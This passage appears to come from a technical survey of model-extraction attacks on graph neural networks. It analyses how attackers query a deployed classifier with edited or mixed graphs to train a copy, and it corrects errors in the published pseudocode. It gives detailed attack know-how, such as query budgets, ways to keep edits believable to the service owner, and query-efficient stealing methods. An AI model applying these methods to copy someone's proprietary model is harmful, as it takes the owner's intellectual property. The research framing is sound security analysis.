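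The loop is older than attacks on graphs. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) described the same sequence for image classifiers. The attacker collects seed inputs, labels them, trains a surrogate, and then repeats rounds of synthetic queries until the query budget runs out.

In the main experiments, the target and the surrogate share a backbone (GraphSAGE, GCN or GIN). Both train with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, at a learning rate of 0.01. Each reported fidelity is an average over five runs. The surrogate trains on the target's labels, not the true ones, so it also learns the target's mistakes.

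### Counting the queries

With $n$ seeds and $N$ rounds, the attacker sends

$$Q = n + Nn = n(N+1)$$

graphs, or $21n$ for 20 rounds. If 10% of ENZYMES means 60 of its 600 proteins, the attacker makes 60 + 20 × 60 = 1,260 queries. The owner trained the target on 480 proteins.

| Dataset | Seed graphs | Queries | Target's training graphs | Queries per training graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
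| ENZYMES | 60 | 1,260 | 480 | 2.6 |
| COIL-DEL | 390 | 8,190 | 3,120 | 2.6 |
| NCI1 | 411 | 8,631 | 3,288 | 2.6 |
| TRIANGLES | 450 | 9,450 | 36,000 | 0.26 |

"10% of the real data" probably means a tenth of all the graphs. One average that Zhu and colleagues report for their generated graphs is 0.01794872 triangles, or 7/390, and 390 is a tenth of all the graphs in COIL-DEL. The phrase could also mean a tenth of the training graphs, which would give 48 seeds and 1,008 queries on ENZYMES.

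"Limited data" here means that the attacker has few real graphs. It can still get many answers from the target, and on three of the four datasets it collects more than twice as many labels as the owner had. The largest budget in GraphIP-Bench is one query per test graph, which would be at most 120 queries on ENZYMES, less than a tenth of what this loop uses.

The 1,260 queries are less useful than 1,260 separate proteins would be, because they are 60 proteins in 21 slightly different versions each, whereas the owner's 480 were all different. How hard the attack is therefore depends on whether real graphs or queries are scarcer. Queries can be very cheap: *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) lists an Amazon price of $0.0001 per online prediction, at which the whole attack on ENZYMES would cost 13 cents. The owner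 of a specialised protein model would presumably charge more or cap the number of queries.

TRIANGLES is a less strict test than its 1% share of the data suggests. The attacker makes far fewer queries than the owner had training graphs, but 1% of this large dataset is still 450 graphs, more than on any of the other three. That is about 45 per class, compared with ten on ENZYMES and four on COIL-DEL. The graphs are also artificial. Anyone can generate random graphs and count their triangles with a short program, so an attacker would have no reason to be short of them. The dataset is useful for testing the method, but we can learn little from it about an attacker for whom real data are expensive.

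*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues more generally that most reported success in model extraction comes from the data the attacker starts with. It recommends focusing on attackers who have between 0 and 5% of the data. Three of Zhu and colleagues' four datasets fall outside that range. But they also report a surrogate trained on the seeds alone, so the effect of the seeds can be separated from that of the synthetic queries.

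### Why uncertain inputs are informative

Suppose a target labels a molecule toxic whenever one measurement, between 0 and 1, exceeds a secret threshold. An attacker who sends random values needs about a thousand queries to locate the threshold to within 0.001. An attacker who always sends the midpoint of the interval that could still contain it needs ten, because each answer halves the interval and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The midpoint's label is the hardest to predict, so querying it teaches the attacker more than querying a value far from it.

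Chandrasekaran and colleagues use this binary search to introduce active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. When a flat surface separates two classes in $d$ dimensions, learning that boundary to within an error $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $d/\varepsilon$ random examples, but only about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ well-chosen ones under suitable assumptions. They argue that model extraction is active learning in which the target supplies the labels, and they extracted most such classifiers with $0.09 worth of queries.

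Graph classifiers are harder to copy than linear ones. Their decision boundaries curve, so a few well-chosen points do not determine the rest of the boundary. There may also be no graph halfway between two others, because an edge is either present or absent.

Choosing examples by uncertainty goes back to Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They wanted to sort newswire headlines by topic without labelling hundreds of thousands of them by hand. Their program trained a classifier starting from three headlines known to belong to the topic, picked the four headlines whose estimated probability of belonging to it was closest to 0.5, obtained their labels, and retrained. It ran this loop 249 times. This reduced the labelling needed for a given quality by a factor of up to 500. However, the topics were very rare, with the rarest making up 0.07% of the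 headlines, so a random sample would have contained almost no examples of them. Savings on that scale are unlikely on ENZYMES, which has 100 proteins in each class.

Lewis and Gale chose examples from existing headlines instead of inventing them, because an invented text would probably be gibberish that a human could not label. A deployed classifier returns a label for any graph in the right format, so an attacker can invent queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this approach query synthesis and think it best describes an extraction attacker.

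The attacker can measure only the surrogate's uncertainty, which is a particular weakness with 60 seeds. Lewis and Gale warned that a single classifier tends to underestimate how uncertain it should be. If the surrogate gives a protein a 99% chance of belonging to class 2 while the target puts it in class 5, querying that protein would be extremely valuable, but uncertainty sampling would skip it. In the early rounds, the surrogate's boundary may lie far from the target's, so queries near the surrogate's boundary may not be near the target's.

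### Three ways to measure uncertainty

Zhu and colleagues give three measures for a graph $g$ and a model $M$. With $y_1$ as the most probable class and $y_2$ as the second most probable,

$$\mathrm{Margin}(g,M) = P_M(y_2\mid g) - P_M(y_1\mid g)$$

$$\mathrm{Max}(g,M) = -P_M(y_1\mid g)$$

$$\mathrm{Entropy}(g,M) = -\sum_{y} P_M(y\mid g)\,\log P_M(y\mid g)$$

A larger value means more uncertainty in each case. The first two are never positive. Here are all three for a pair of invented predictions over three classes, using natural logarithms:

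| Prediction | Margin | Max | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | 0.69 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | −0.1 | −0.4 | 1.09 |

The first graph is more uncertain by margin because its two most probable classes are tied, but entropy and maximum confidence rank the second as more uncertain because its probabilities are spread fairly evenly across all the classes.

The better choice depends on what the attacker wants from a query. Entropy measures how much information the target's label would provide on average if the surrogate's probabilities were right. It is 1 bit for the first graph and about 1.57 bits for the second. However, the first graph is exactly on the boundary between two classes, so its label helps locate that boundary.

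With two classes, as in NCI1, all three measures depend only on the larger probability, so they always rank graphs in the same order. Even with the 100 classes of COIL-DEL, fidelity changed by no more than two points when Zhu and colleagues ran MSA-AU with each measure. Their margin results for COIL-DEL are identical to their main results, so the main experiments on that dataset evidently used margin.

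### From a gradient to an edited graph

MSA-AU has to find edges whose addition or removal would make the surrogate less sure. It uses the gradient for this, treating the entries of the adjacency matrix as if they could take any value between 0 and 1. For a quantity $\mathcal{L}$ computed from the graph, *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a paper on attacks against node classifiers, gives the estimated effect of one edit as

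$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}}\cdot M_{ij}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the edit adds an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, and −1 if it removes one. To reduce $\mathcal{L}$, an attacker adds missing edges whose gradient is negative and removes existing edges whose gradient is positive.

MSA-AU computes these gradients on the surrogate, which runs on the attacker's own computer, so it can do this without querying the target. It then scores each position in the matrix by the size of its gradient, or zero if editing that position would push in the wrong direction. The attack flips positions in order of score, highest first, up to 5% of the matrix.

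Ethanol, with the averaging rule for GraphSAGE, gives a small example if we ignore the 5% cap, which would forbid any change to so small a graph. The first number in ethanol's pooled vector was 0.722, and the dividing line for alcohols was 0.65. A surrogate that uses this dividing line becomes less certain as the number approaches 0.65, so the attacker wants to lower it. Each edge occupies two positions in the matrix, so the predicted change below combines the gradients at both.

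| Edit | Predicted change | Actual change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link the first carbon to the oxygen | −0.083 | −0.056 | a ring |
| Cut the link between the carbons | −0.037 | −0.056 | two pieces |
| Cut the link between carbon and oxygen | −0.009 | −0.056 | two pieces |

The gradient gets all three directions right but scores the first edit nine times as high as the last. All three edits actually have the same effect, each bringing the number to 0.667. A gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change, and adding an edge to a three-atom molecule is a large one. Each edge matters less in a protein with 33 nodes, so the estimates should usually be better there.

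Going further down the list can also overshoot the boundary. The first edit turns ethanol into a ring, and the second removes the bond between the carbons, leaving the oxygen in the middle. The result is dimethyl ether, with a value of 0.556. Ethanol was 0.072 above the boundary and the ether is 0.094 below it, so after two edits that each looked helpful, the surrogate is more confident in its answer than it was at the start.

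The attack in *The Confidence Trap* reduces this problem by recomputing the gradient after every edit, whereas MSA-AU computes it once per graph. Recomputing would take little compute for graphs this small. A 33-node protein has only 528 pairs of nodes, so an attacker could even skip the gradient and run the surrogate on every possible single edit, still without querying the target.

### Keeping the edits believable

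MSA-AU does not change node features. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a social network in which following the gradient could produce a seven-year-old user with more than 20 years of work experience. The service might reject such a query or flag the account that sent it. Molecular features pose a similar problem, because an atom cannot be 80% carbon and 20% oxygen.

But edges can also contradict the features. The nodes of a COIL-DEL graph are corner points in a picture, and a geometric rule called Delaunay triangulation determines the edges from their positions. If an attacker flips an edge without moving the points, the conversion from pictures generally could not have produced the resulting graph. In a molecule, an added bond can give a carbon atom more bonds than it can form. An owner could catch some edited graphs by checking these rules, without any machine learning.

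After each flip, Zhu and colleagues compare the edited graph's statistics with the original's, and they stop editing when the difference passes a limit. For the degree distribution, which records how many nodes have each number of links, the limit is 0.05. They call this the authenticity constraint. They also stop if the graph's uncertainty has moved too far from the original's. The ethanol example suggests why some check after each flip is useful, though limiting the change in uncertainty seems odd in an attack that looks for uncertainty.

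Their figures suggest that the constraint works reasonably well. In a comparison apparently made on COIL-DEL, MSA-AU changed the degree distribution by 0.026 and the number of triangles by about 4 on average, where a typical graph has roughly 34 triangles. Zhu and colleagues don't define the distance, so it is unclear how strict the limit of 0.05 is. If the distance were the share of nodes whose degree changes, one new edge in a 22-node graph would affect two nodes, or 9%, and the attack would have to stop after a single flip. However, the reported average is too small for that measure.

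The constraint probably matters more than the 5% cap, which is looser than it sounds. Five per cent of the matrix for an ENZYMES protein is 54 positions, or 27 edges, and the average protein has only 62 edges. According to *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022), attacks that edit graphs generally change at most 5% of the edges, which here would be three.

### Problems in the published algorithm

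Anyone who followed the pseudocode for MSA-AU literally would build a different attack from the one that Zhu and colleagues describe in their text.

The pseudocode edits the graph in the wrong direction. It adds an edge where the gradient of the uncertainty is negative and removes one where it is positive. By the formula above, both edits lower the uncertainty. On ethanol, this rule would give all three helpful edits a score of zero. An attack that raises a quantity needs the opposite rule, as in GradArgmax, from *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018). *Graph Transplant* (2021) also describes adding edges where the gradient is positive and removing them where it is negative.

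The most likely explanation is a confusion between two conventions. The University of Maryland's *Active Learning* (2014), a set of lecture slides, writes the margin as $P(y_1) - P(y_2)$ and selects the example with the smallest value. If Zhu and colleagues' program minimises that quantity, its sign rule is correct and only the formula in the paper is reversed. They also describe moving against the gradient to increase uncertainty, which makes sense only for a loss the attacker wants to reduce.

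Another line measures the edited graph's uncertainty on the target instead of the surrogate. A hard-label attacker cannot do this, because the service returns only a class name, and treating that as a probability of 1 gives every graph a margin of −1. The check also follows every flip, so with up to 54 flips for each of the 1,200 synthetic proteins, the attacker would need as many as 64,800 extra queries on ENZYMES. This is probably a mistake, because the rest of the paper computes uncertainty on the surrogate and equates the number of queries with the size of the pool. If the experiments did use the target's probabilities, the attacker had information that the stated assumptions rule out.

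The same check stops the editing when the uncertainty exceeds 0.1. Margin and maximum confidence never exceed 0, so neither can trigger the stop. Entropy exceeds 0.1 as soon as a two-class prediction is less certain than about 98%, so the editing would nearly always end after the first flip. A limit of 0.1 on the change in uncertainty would work with all three measures and match the text's description of a difference from the original graph.

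Two smaller details in the pseudocode affect attempts to reproduce the results. It flips one position in the matrix, although an undirected edge occupies two. It also checks the limits after making a flip and does not undo the flip that breaks them, so the graph it returns can be just outside them.

These problems in the pseudocode make the attack harder to reproduce and make it harder to tell exactly which component improves the surrogate. They don't show that the reported results are wrong, since the actual program may well differ from the pseudocode.

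### Methods borrowed from images

Zhu and colleagues compare MSA-AU with two older methods that also use the surrogate's gradient, both designed for images. Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, or JbDA, comes from Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They had first tried sending random noise to the target, and the resulting surrogates learned nothing useful, probably because noise looks nothing like real inputs. JbDA instead takes a small step away from each image $x$ that the attacker already has:

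$$x' = x + \lambda\cdot\mathrm{sgn}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]\big)$$

Here $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the label the target gave the image, $J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]$ is the gradient of the surrogate's score for that label, and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry. Every pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. As written, the step raises the score for the label the image already has. Juuti and colleagues instead describe the method with the gradient of the loss, which pushes the image towards a different class.

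JbDA makes a new image from every image collected so far, including the synthetic ones, so the pool doubles each round. Juuti and colleagues reached 102,400 images from 100 seeds in ten rounds. At that rate, 60 proteins would become almost 63 million after 20 rounds. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) limits the growth by adding only a fixed number of new images per round after the first few rounds. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every method in their comparison the same number of synthetic graphs.

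Juuti and colleagues found another drawback in JbDA. If the surrogate changes little between rounds, the new images start to overlap and provide no new information. Their alternative, T-RND, picks a class at random and moves the image towards it. The best version does this in several smaller steps, which raised agreement with the target by 11 points over single-step JbDA on a dataset of traffic signs. Randomly shifting the colours, without using a gradient, raised it by 24 points, although it lowered agreement by 7 points on handwritten digits. Juuti and colleagues think the colour changes helped because the traffic sign images vary so much in contrast. Changes that resemble the natural variation in the data can evidently improve agreement more than changes aimed at the boundary.

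Both methods rely on small steps, which don't work for edges because an edge is either present (1) or absent (0). Changing a pixel from 0.50 to 0.60 still leaves a valid image, but changing a missing edge from 0 to 0.1 doesn't create an edge, and rounding returns it to 0. Zhu and colleagues adapted the two methods by treating the adjacency matrix as continuous, adding a little noise along the gradient, and converting the result back into a graph, though they don't explain how the conversion works.

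The 0.1 could be read as a 10% chance of an edge. A COIL-DEL graph has about 231 pairs of nodes, 54 of which are linked. If half the gradients point each way, a step of 0.1 adds about nine edges and removes about three. That is close to the number of changes that MSA-AU's cap allows, but which edges change is random. Because the sign function discards the size of each gradient, an edit with a large effect is no more likely than one with almost none. This does little harm with images, since every pixel changes at once and the small effects add up.

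The average changes to the graphs show the difference. The clustering coefficient in the last column measures how often two neighbours of a node are linked to each other.

| Method | Degree distribution | Number of triangles | Clustering coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JbDA | 0.117 | 11.6 | 0.077 |
| T-RND | 0.221 | 160.6 | 0.051 |
| MSA-AU | 0.026 | 4.1 | 0.019 |

T-RND changes the triangle count by more than four times the number of triangles in a typical graph, so the graphs it sends look little like the seeds. MSA-AU does better in this table partly because it is the only one of the three designed to stop when the statistics change too much.

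Treating edges as continuous can work better than this. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) gives every edge a probability of being flipped, optimises those probabilities under a limit on the total number of flips, and then samples a graph from them. It applies this to both graph and node classification. A version aimed at uncertainty, or GradArgmax with the same statistical limits as MSA-AU, would have been a tougher comparison than the two image methods. In Zhu and colleagues' main comparison, MSA-AU copies the target better than both image methods in every case but one, where it ties with JbDA. Part of that lead may come from a poor translation of the image methods from pixels to edges.

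## Keeping the queries different from one another

MSA-AU contains no random step. It starts every round from the same seed graphs and ranks the possible edits by the surrogate's gradient, so an unchanged surrogate would produce the same queries. This hardly matters in the early rounds, when the surrogate changes a lot. Once the surrogate converges, further training barely moves its boundary, and Zhu and colleagues argue that the edits in round 20 then look much like those in round 19. The target gives a repeated graph the same label as before, so the attacker learns nothing from the query. On ENZYMES, a fully repeated round would waste 60 of the 1,260 queries.

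### Redundancy in active learning

A similar problem arose in active learning when researchers began labelling examples in batches to save the time of retraining a large network after every label. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, copied every image in a set of handwritten digits twice and added a little noise. They scored each image by how much the predictions of several plausible versions of the model differed, and took the ten with the highest scores. Copies of an image have nearly the same score, so this method tends to pick them together, and it did worse than picking images at random.

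Adding up the scores is a mistake because it counts shared information more than once. If three copies of an image each score 0.8 bits of information, the sum is 2.4 bits, but after the first copy is labelled, the other two add almost nothing. Kirsch and colleagues' method estimates what the labels of the whole batch would reveal together. On the ordinary digits, it typically needed 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 120 for the method that scores images separately.

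MSA-AU has a slightly different problem, which is that its queries repeat between rounds. Within one round they come from different seeds, so they differ about as much as the seeds do. *SIMILAR* (2021) notes that most active-learning methods do not ensure diversity across rounds either. But an ordinary active learner is less likely to repeat itself, because training on an uncertain example usually makes the model more confident about that example and its near copies, and the learner then selects different ones. MSA-AU computes its gradient at the original seed, not at the edited graph, so training on last round's edit changes the next edit only if it also changes the gradient at the seed.

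### Mixing graphs

MSA-AD, the second of Zhu and colleagues' attacks, makes new graphs by combining real ones. The idea comes from mixup, a common way to enlarge image training sets. As *GDM* (2023) describes it, mixup takes a weighted average $\lambda a + (1-\lambda)b$ of two examples' inputs and averages their labels with the same weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.7$, a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog become a blurred picture labelled "70% cat, 30% dog".

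*GDM* gives three reasons why averaging two examples fails for graphs. Two graphs may have different numbers of nodes, their nodes have no natural order, and an average of "edge" and "no edge" is not an edge. Node order matters even when the sizes match, because mixing under an arbitrary order produces noisy graphs, as *Graph Mixup with Soft Alignments* (2023) warns. *Graph Transplant* mentions an earlier method that avoids these problems by averaging the vectors that two graphs have after pooling. That works for training a model but not for querying a service, because an attacker has to send the service a graph.

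MSA-AD swaps small pieces of equal size, matches their nodes by importance, and copies edges whole. For each seed graph, it does the following in each round:

1. Pick a second seed graph at random, leaving out any partner from an earlier round.
2. Pick a random node in each graph and grow a connected cluster around it, up to 10% of the graph's nodes.
3. Match the two clusters' nodes by importance, highest with highest and lowest with lowest.
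4. Replace the first graph's cluster with the second's, both the features and the links inside it. Links from the cluster to the rest of the graph stay where they are.

The attacker doesn't have to guess a label such as "70% toxic" for the result, because the target supplies one.

Because no pair can be reused, the attacker needs a minimum number of seeds. With $n$ seeds there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and 20 rounds use $20n$ of them, so the attacker needs at least 41 seeds. The 60 proteins from ENZYMES give 1,770 pairs, which is enough for 1,200 synthetic graphs. An attacker with fewer seeds could presumably reuse pairs with different starting nodes, which would usually still give a new graph.

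None of these steps uses the surrogate, so an attacker could generate all 1,200 graphs before sending the first query, and they would not become more alike as the surrogate converges. Not needing the surrogate also helps at the start, when it has been trained on 60 proteins and is a poor guide to what is uncertain. *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020) likewise distinguishes, for text, uncertainty sampling, which needs a model that has already had some training, from diversity sampling, which can begin without one.

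### PageRank and a worked swap

Zhu and colleagues measure a node's importance with PageRank, which *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) introduced for ranking web pages. It imagines a surfer who keeps following random links and sometimes jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run. On a graph with $n$ nodes, where node $u$ has $d(u)$ links, the score of node $v$ is

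$$\pi(v) = \frac{1-c}{n} + c\sum_{u\in\mathcal{N}(v)}\frac{\pi(u)}{d(u)}$$

where $c$ is the probability of following a link instead of jumping, usually 0.85.

The purpose here is to avoid replacing a hub with a barely connected node. Sorting nodes by their number of links would have much the same effect. *PageRank in Undirected Random Graphs* (Avrachenkov, Kadavankandy and colleagues, 2017) shows that on certain kinds of large random graphs, PageRank is close to a mixture of the jump probabilities and the nodes' shares of all links. If a jump is equally likely to land on any node, that mixture ranks nodes by their number of links. The match is not exact on small graphs. *A Note on the PageRank of Undirected Graphs* (Grolmusz, 2012) reports that the standard PageRank is proportional to the number of links only if all nodes have the same number.

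Butanol and methyl acetate make a convenient example because each has five non-hydrogen atoms. Butanol is a chain, C–C–C–C–O, with atoms numbered 1 to 5 from the left. Methyl acetate has a central carbon bonded to a carbon, an oxygen, and a second oxygen that links it to an end carbon. Ten per cent of five atoms is less than one, so the example instead swaps atoms 1 to 3 of butanol for the central carbon, linking oxygen and end carbon of methyl acetate.

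| Rank in cluster | Butanol | PageRank | Methyl acetate | PageRank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | atom 2, carbon | 0.246 | central carbon | 0.358 |
| 2 | atom 3, carbon | 0.239 | linking oxygen | 0.245 |
| 3 | atom 1, carbon | 0.135 | end carbon | 0.134 |

Atoms 2 and 3 of butanol have two links each, but atom 2 scores slightly higher because a surfer who follows a link from atom 1 always lands on atom 2.

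After the swap, atom 3 is an oxygen and atoms 1 and 2 are carbons. In methyl acetate the linking oxygen joins the other two atoms of the cluster, so atom 3 is now linked to atoms 1 and 2, which are no longer linked to each other. Atom 3 also keeps its link to atom 4, so the new graph contains an oxygen with three neighbours, although an oxygen in an ordinary molecule forms only two bonds. The target would still return a label for this graph.

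The pseudocode could also mean that the attacker computes PageRank within each cluster separately. Then the middle atom ranks highest in both clusters, the oxygen replaces atom 2, and the result is C–O–C–C–O, which is 2-methoxyethanol, a real solvent. Zhu and colleagues describe computing the scores on the whole graphs in advance, so they probably used the first version.

### What the swap changes

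A typical COIL-DEL graph has about 22 nodes, and 10% of that is two nodes. A connected cluster of two nodes is always a single edge, so swapping it for another connected pair changes only the features and leaves the adjacency matrix as it was. Consistent with this, MSA-AD changed the degree distribution by 0.00002 on average, less than a thousandth of the change MSA-AU made, and the number of triangles by 0.018. So on COIL-DEL, MSA-AD does little more than copy features. On ENZYMES and NCI1, where 10% is about three nodes, the structure can change as well.

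Zhu and colleagues do not say how to match nodes between graphs of different sizes. A one-to-one match needs equal numbers, but 10% of a 20-node graph is two nodes and 10% of a 40-node graph is four. Using the smaller number would solve this and would also make structural changes rarer.

Graphs in TRIANGLES have about 21 nodes, and the correct class depends only on the number of triangles. A two-node swap cannot change that number, so the attacker mostly learns how the target reacts to features that should not matter. This can still help fidelity, because matching the target's mistakes counts as agreement.

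MSA-AU does not change node features because edited values can contradict one another. MSA-AD copies a node's whole row of features from another real graph, so every row describes a real node. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how realistic the mixed graphs' features are, reasoning that copying does not create new values.

That argument applies to each node on its own but not to the node in its new surroundings, as the oxygen with three neighbours shows. In COIL-DEL, the features are positions in a picture, so a corner point copied from another picture may land far from the points it is linked to. Matching by importance reduces such conflicts in molecules, where the number of links is related to the type of atom, but it does not reduce them when the features are positions.

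### Mixing first, then raising uncertainty

The third attack, MSA-AUD, applies both methods to every seed. Zhu and colleagues give two orders for the steps. Their introduction puts the uncertainty step first, while their detailed description and pseudocode start with mixing, then edit the mixed graph's edges to lower the surrogate's confidence. The second order is more likely to be the one they ran, and it makes more sense.

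If mixing came last, it could undo the uncertainty that the edits had created. In the earlier example, linking ethanol's first carbon to its oxygen gave a score of 0.667, close to the dividing line of 0.65. If a swap then replaced the oxygen with a carbon, the score would jump to 1 and the surrogate's prediction would no longer be uncertain. When mixing comes first, the attacker computes the surrogate's gradient on a graph that already contains the copied nodes, so the edits suit the graph that will be sent. Mixing also gives each round a different starting graph, so even a surrogate that has stopped changing can produce new edits.

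The authenticity check compares the final graph with the mixed one, not with a real graph, so the swap could move the graph away from the original and the edits could move it further without exceeding the limit. At 10%, the swap changes so little structure that this hardly matters, but it could matter with larger clusters.

Zhu and colleagues want diversity mainly for the late rounds, when MSA-AU's queries start to repeat. By contrast, Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, often found that diversity sampling did better early and uncertainty sampling did better later. These findings are compatible because the two methods draw on different examples. Ash and colleagues choose from a large pool of real examples, most of them still unlabelled, so they can keep finding new ones that a well-trained model is unsure about. MSA-AU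 has only edited versions of the same few seeds, and these run out.

### The diversity measurement

To test whether mixing makes the queries more varied, Zhu and colleagues generated graphs with each attack in rounds 19 and 20 and ran them through the target. They then computed the sum of squared differences between the target's outputs in the two rounds:

$$D = \sum_{c}\big(z_c(g_{19}) - z_c(g_{20})\big)^2$$

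where $z_c$ is the output for class $c$. For MSA-AU the values cluster around zero. For MSA-AD they peak at about 500, and MSA-AUD looks similar to MSA-AD.

If each value compares two graphs, the outputs cannot be probabilities, because $D$ for probabilities is at most 2, reached when the target is certain of one class in round 19 and of another in round 20. The outputs are probably the raw scores the network computes before softmax, which makes 500 hard to interpret. Adding the same number to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so with 100 classes a shift of about 2.24 in every score would give $D = 500$ and exactly the same answer. Going from scores of (1.0, 1.1) to (1.1, 1.0) gives $D = 0.02$ but flips the label. An attacker who receives hard labels would notice only the second change.

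The result for MSA-AU is still good evidence that its late queries bring little new information, since the target's outputs barely differ. It is weaker evidence for Zhu and colleagues' explanation that the edits in the two rounds are nearly identical, because the edits may instead differ in ways that hardly affect the target. MSA-AD also changes features, which MSA-AU never does, and this could produce much of the gap between them if the target's outputs depend more on features than on edges. Counting the edge flips that the two rounds have in common would settle whether the edits are nearly identical.

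### Other ways to define diversity

Zhu and colleagues measure diversity by the spread in the target's output, and other definitions could rank the attacks differently. MSA-AD's queries on COIL-DEL hardly vary in structure, because all 21 versions of a typical seed have the same edges. MSA-AU alters about four triangles per graph, so its pool may well be more structurally varied over the early rounds.

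Another option is to count how many classes appear among the returned labels. With only about four seeds for each of COIL-DEL's 100 classes, some classes could be missing even if the raw scores are far apart. One of Cora's classes was missing in Song and colleagues' experiments.

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, define diversity as coverage. They represent each example by the vector that the network computes for it, then choose a fixed number of examples to label so as to minimise the covering radius, which is the largest distance from any example to its nearest labelled one. Under some assumptions, including a model that fits its labelled examples perfectly, they prove that this radius limits the model's average error on the whole dataset. Suppose eleven examples lie on a line at the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and those at 0 and 10 are labelled.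 The radius is 5. Labelling the examples at 1 and 2 would reduce it only to 4, but labelling just the one at 5 would reduce it to 2.

By this standard, MSA-AU and MSA-AD probably do poorly, since they stay close to the seeds and leave distant regions uncovered. Other methods generate more varied graphs. *From Moments to Models* (2025), for example, describes each class by several graphons, which are statistical models for generating random graphs, and uses them to make mixed graphs. Its method gave the highest classification accuracy on six of seven TUDataset benchmarks, but it had a full training set, and four graphs per class may be too few to estimate graphons.

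Coverage also depends on meaningful vectors. Ash and colleagues found that Sener and Savarese's method often did worse than random choice on complex images when the network was not convolutional. A surrogate trained on a handful of graphs could have the same weakness.

Ash and colleagues' own method, BADGE, combines diversity and uncertainty in one measure. For each candidate it treats the model's prediction as the true label and computes the gradient that training on it would produce in the last layer. If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $p_i$ the probability of class $i$ and $z$ the example's vector before that layer, the squared length of the gradient is

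$$\lVert g\rVert^2 = \Big(\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_{\hat{y}}\Big)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

The factor in brackets is 0.5 for an undecided prediction of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 0.0006 for a confident one of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), so uncertain examples have long gradients. Near copies have almost the same gradient. BADGE picks examples one at a time, favouring those whose gradients are far from those of the examples already picked, so it avoids both confident examples and repeats. MSA-AUD generates one graph per seed in each round and sends them all, without any such selection.

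## Extraction with few queries or no real data

MSA-AUD sends every graph it generates to the target, which suits an attacker who can make many queries but has few real graphs. Many attackers have more data than queries. Someone who has crawled a social network or downloaded a citation database may hold thousands of unlabelled nodes but be allowed only a hundred queries. That attacker can choose the queries more carefully, learn more from each answer, or do most of the training without the target. StealGNN uses no real data, but it needs a very large number of answers from the target. Nearly all the research on these methods concerns node classifiers.

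### Choosing nodes over several rounds

CEGA is an attack from 2025, named after the paper "A Cost-Effective Approach for Graph-Based Model Extraction and Acquisition". It starts with a graph of unlabelled nodes and spends its budget over several rounds, using the answers so far to pick the next nodes. Song and colleagues describe three criteria for the choice:

- Centrality: CEGA computes PageRank over the whole graph to find the most connected nodes.
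- Uncertainty: it uses soft labels to estimate how undecided the prediction for a node is.
- Diversity: it groups the nodes' embeddings with K-means and uses the groups to spread the queries out.

K-means divides points into a fixed number of clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

Each criterion has a weakness that the others can offset. The most central papers in a citation network may all come from one field, and the most uncertain ones may be nearly identical, like the duplicated digits in Kirsch and colleagues' experiment. But to combine the criteria, the attacker needs the whole graph to compute PageRank and a service that returns probabilities.

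Zhao and colleagues call CEGA the most sample-efficient of their twelve attacks on homophilic graphs. They measure efficiency as the budget at which an attack reaches 90% of its own best fidelity, so an attack that barely improves also scores well. On the Computers graph, the Realistic attack, which predicts missing links, counts as very efficient because its fidelity is 64.5% at the smallest budget and 67.0% at the largest, although several other attacks end up near or above 80%. CEGA does badly on this graph, rising from 36.0% to 54.1%, with standard deviations of 25 and 33 points over three runs. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the high number of links per product, which they say destabilises node selection based on centrality.

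### Getting more from each answer

In Shen and colleagues' attack, the surrogate learns to place each node's vector close to the target's response for that node. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, argue that this wastes information. Each query to the target costs money and risks detection, while the attacker can run the surrogate as often as they like. Their attacker has the same kind of data as Shen and colleagues' and also receives embeddings, soft labels or positions on a map. The training goes as follows:

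1. Query the target with the original graph and store its responses.
2. Alter the graph's links and features, and run the surrogate on the altered version.
3. Convert each node's stored response and its surrogate vector into two vectors of the same length, $t_i$ and $s_i$.
4. Adjust the surrogate so that $t_i$ and $s_i$ become more similar to each other and less similar to the vectors of other nodes.

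The attacker can repeat steps 2 to 4 with new alterations and send no further queries. This is contrastive learning, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{J} = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell_i(t,s)+\ell_i(s,t)\big],\qquad \ell_i(x,y)=\log\frac{e^{c(x_i,y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{c(x_i,y_k)/\tau}+\sum_{k\neq i}e^{c(y_i,y_k)/\tau}}$$

where $c$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose the surrogate's vector for node 1 has a similarity of 0.9 with the target's response for node 1 and 0.8 with its response for node 2. A loss based only on distance would be nearly satisfied, although the surrogate can hardly tell the two nodes apart. With $\tau = 0.1$, and leaving out the second sum, the fraction is $e^9/(e^9+e^8) = 0.73$. Reducing the second similarity to 0.2 raises it to 0.999, so the loss rewards the surrogate for separating the nodes.

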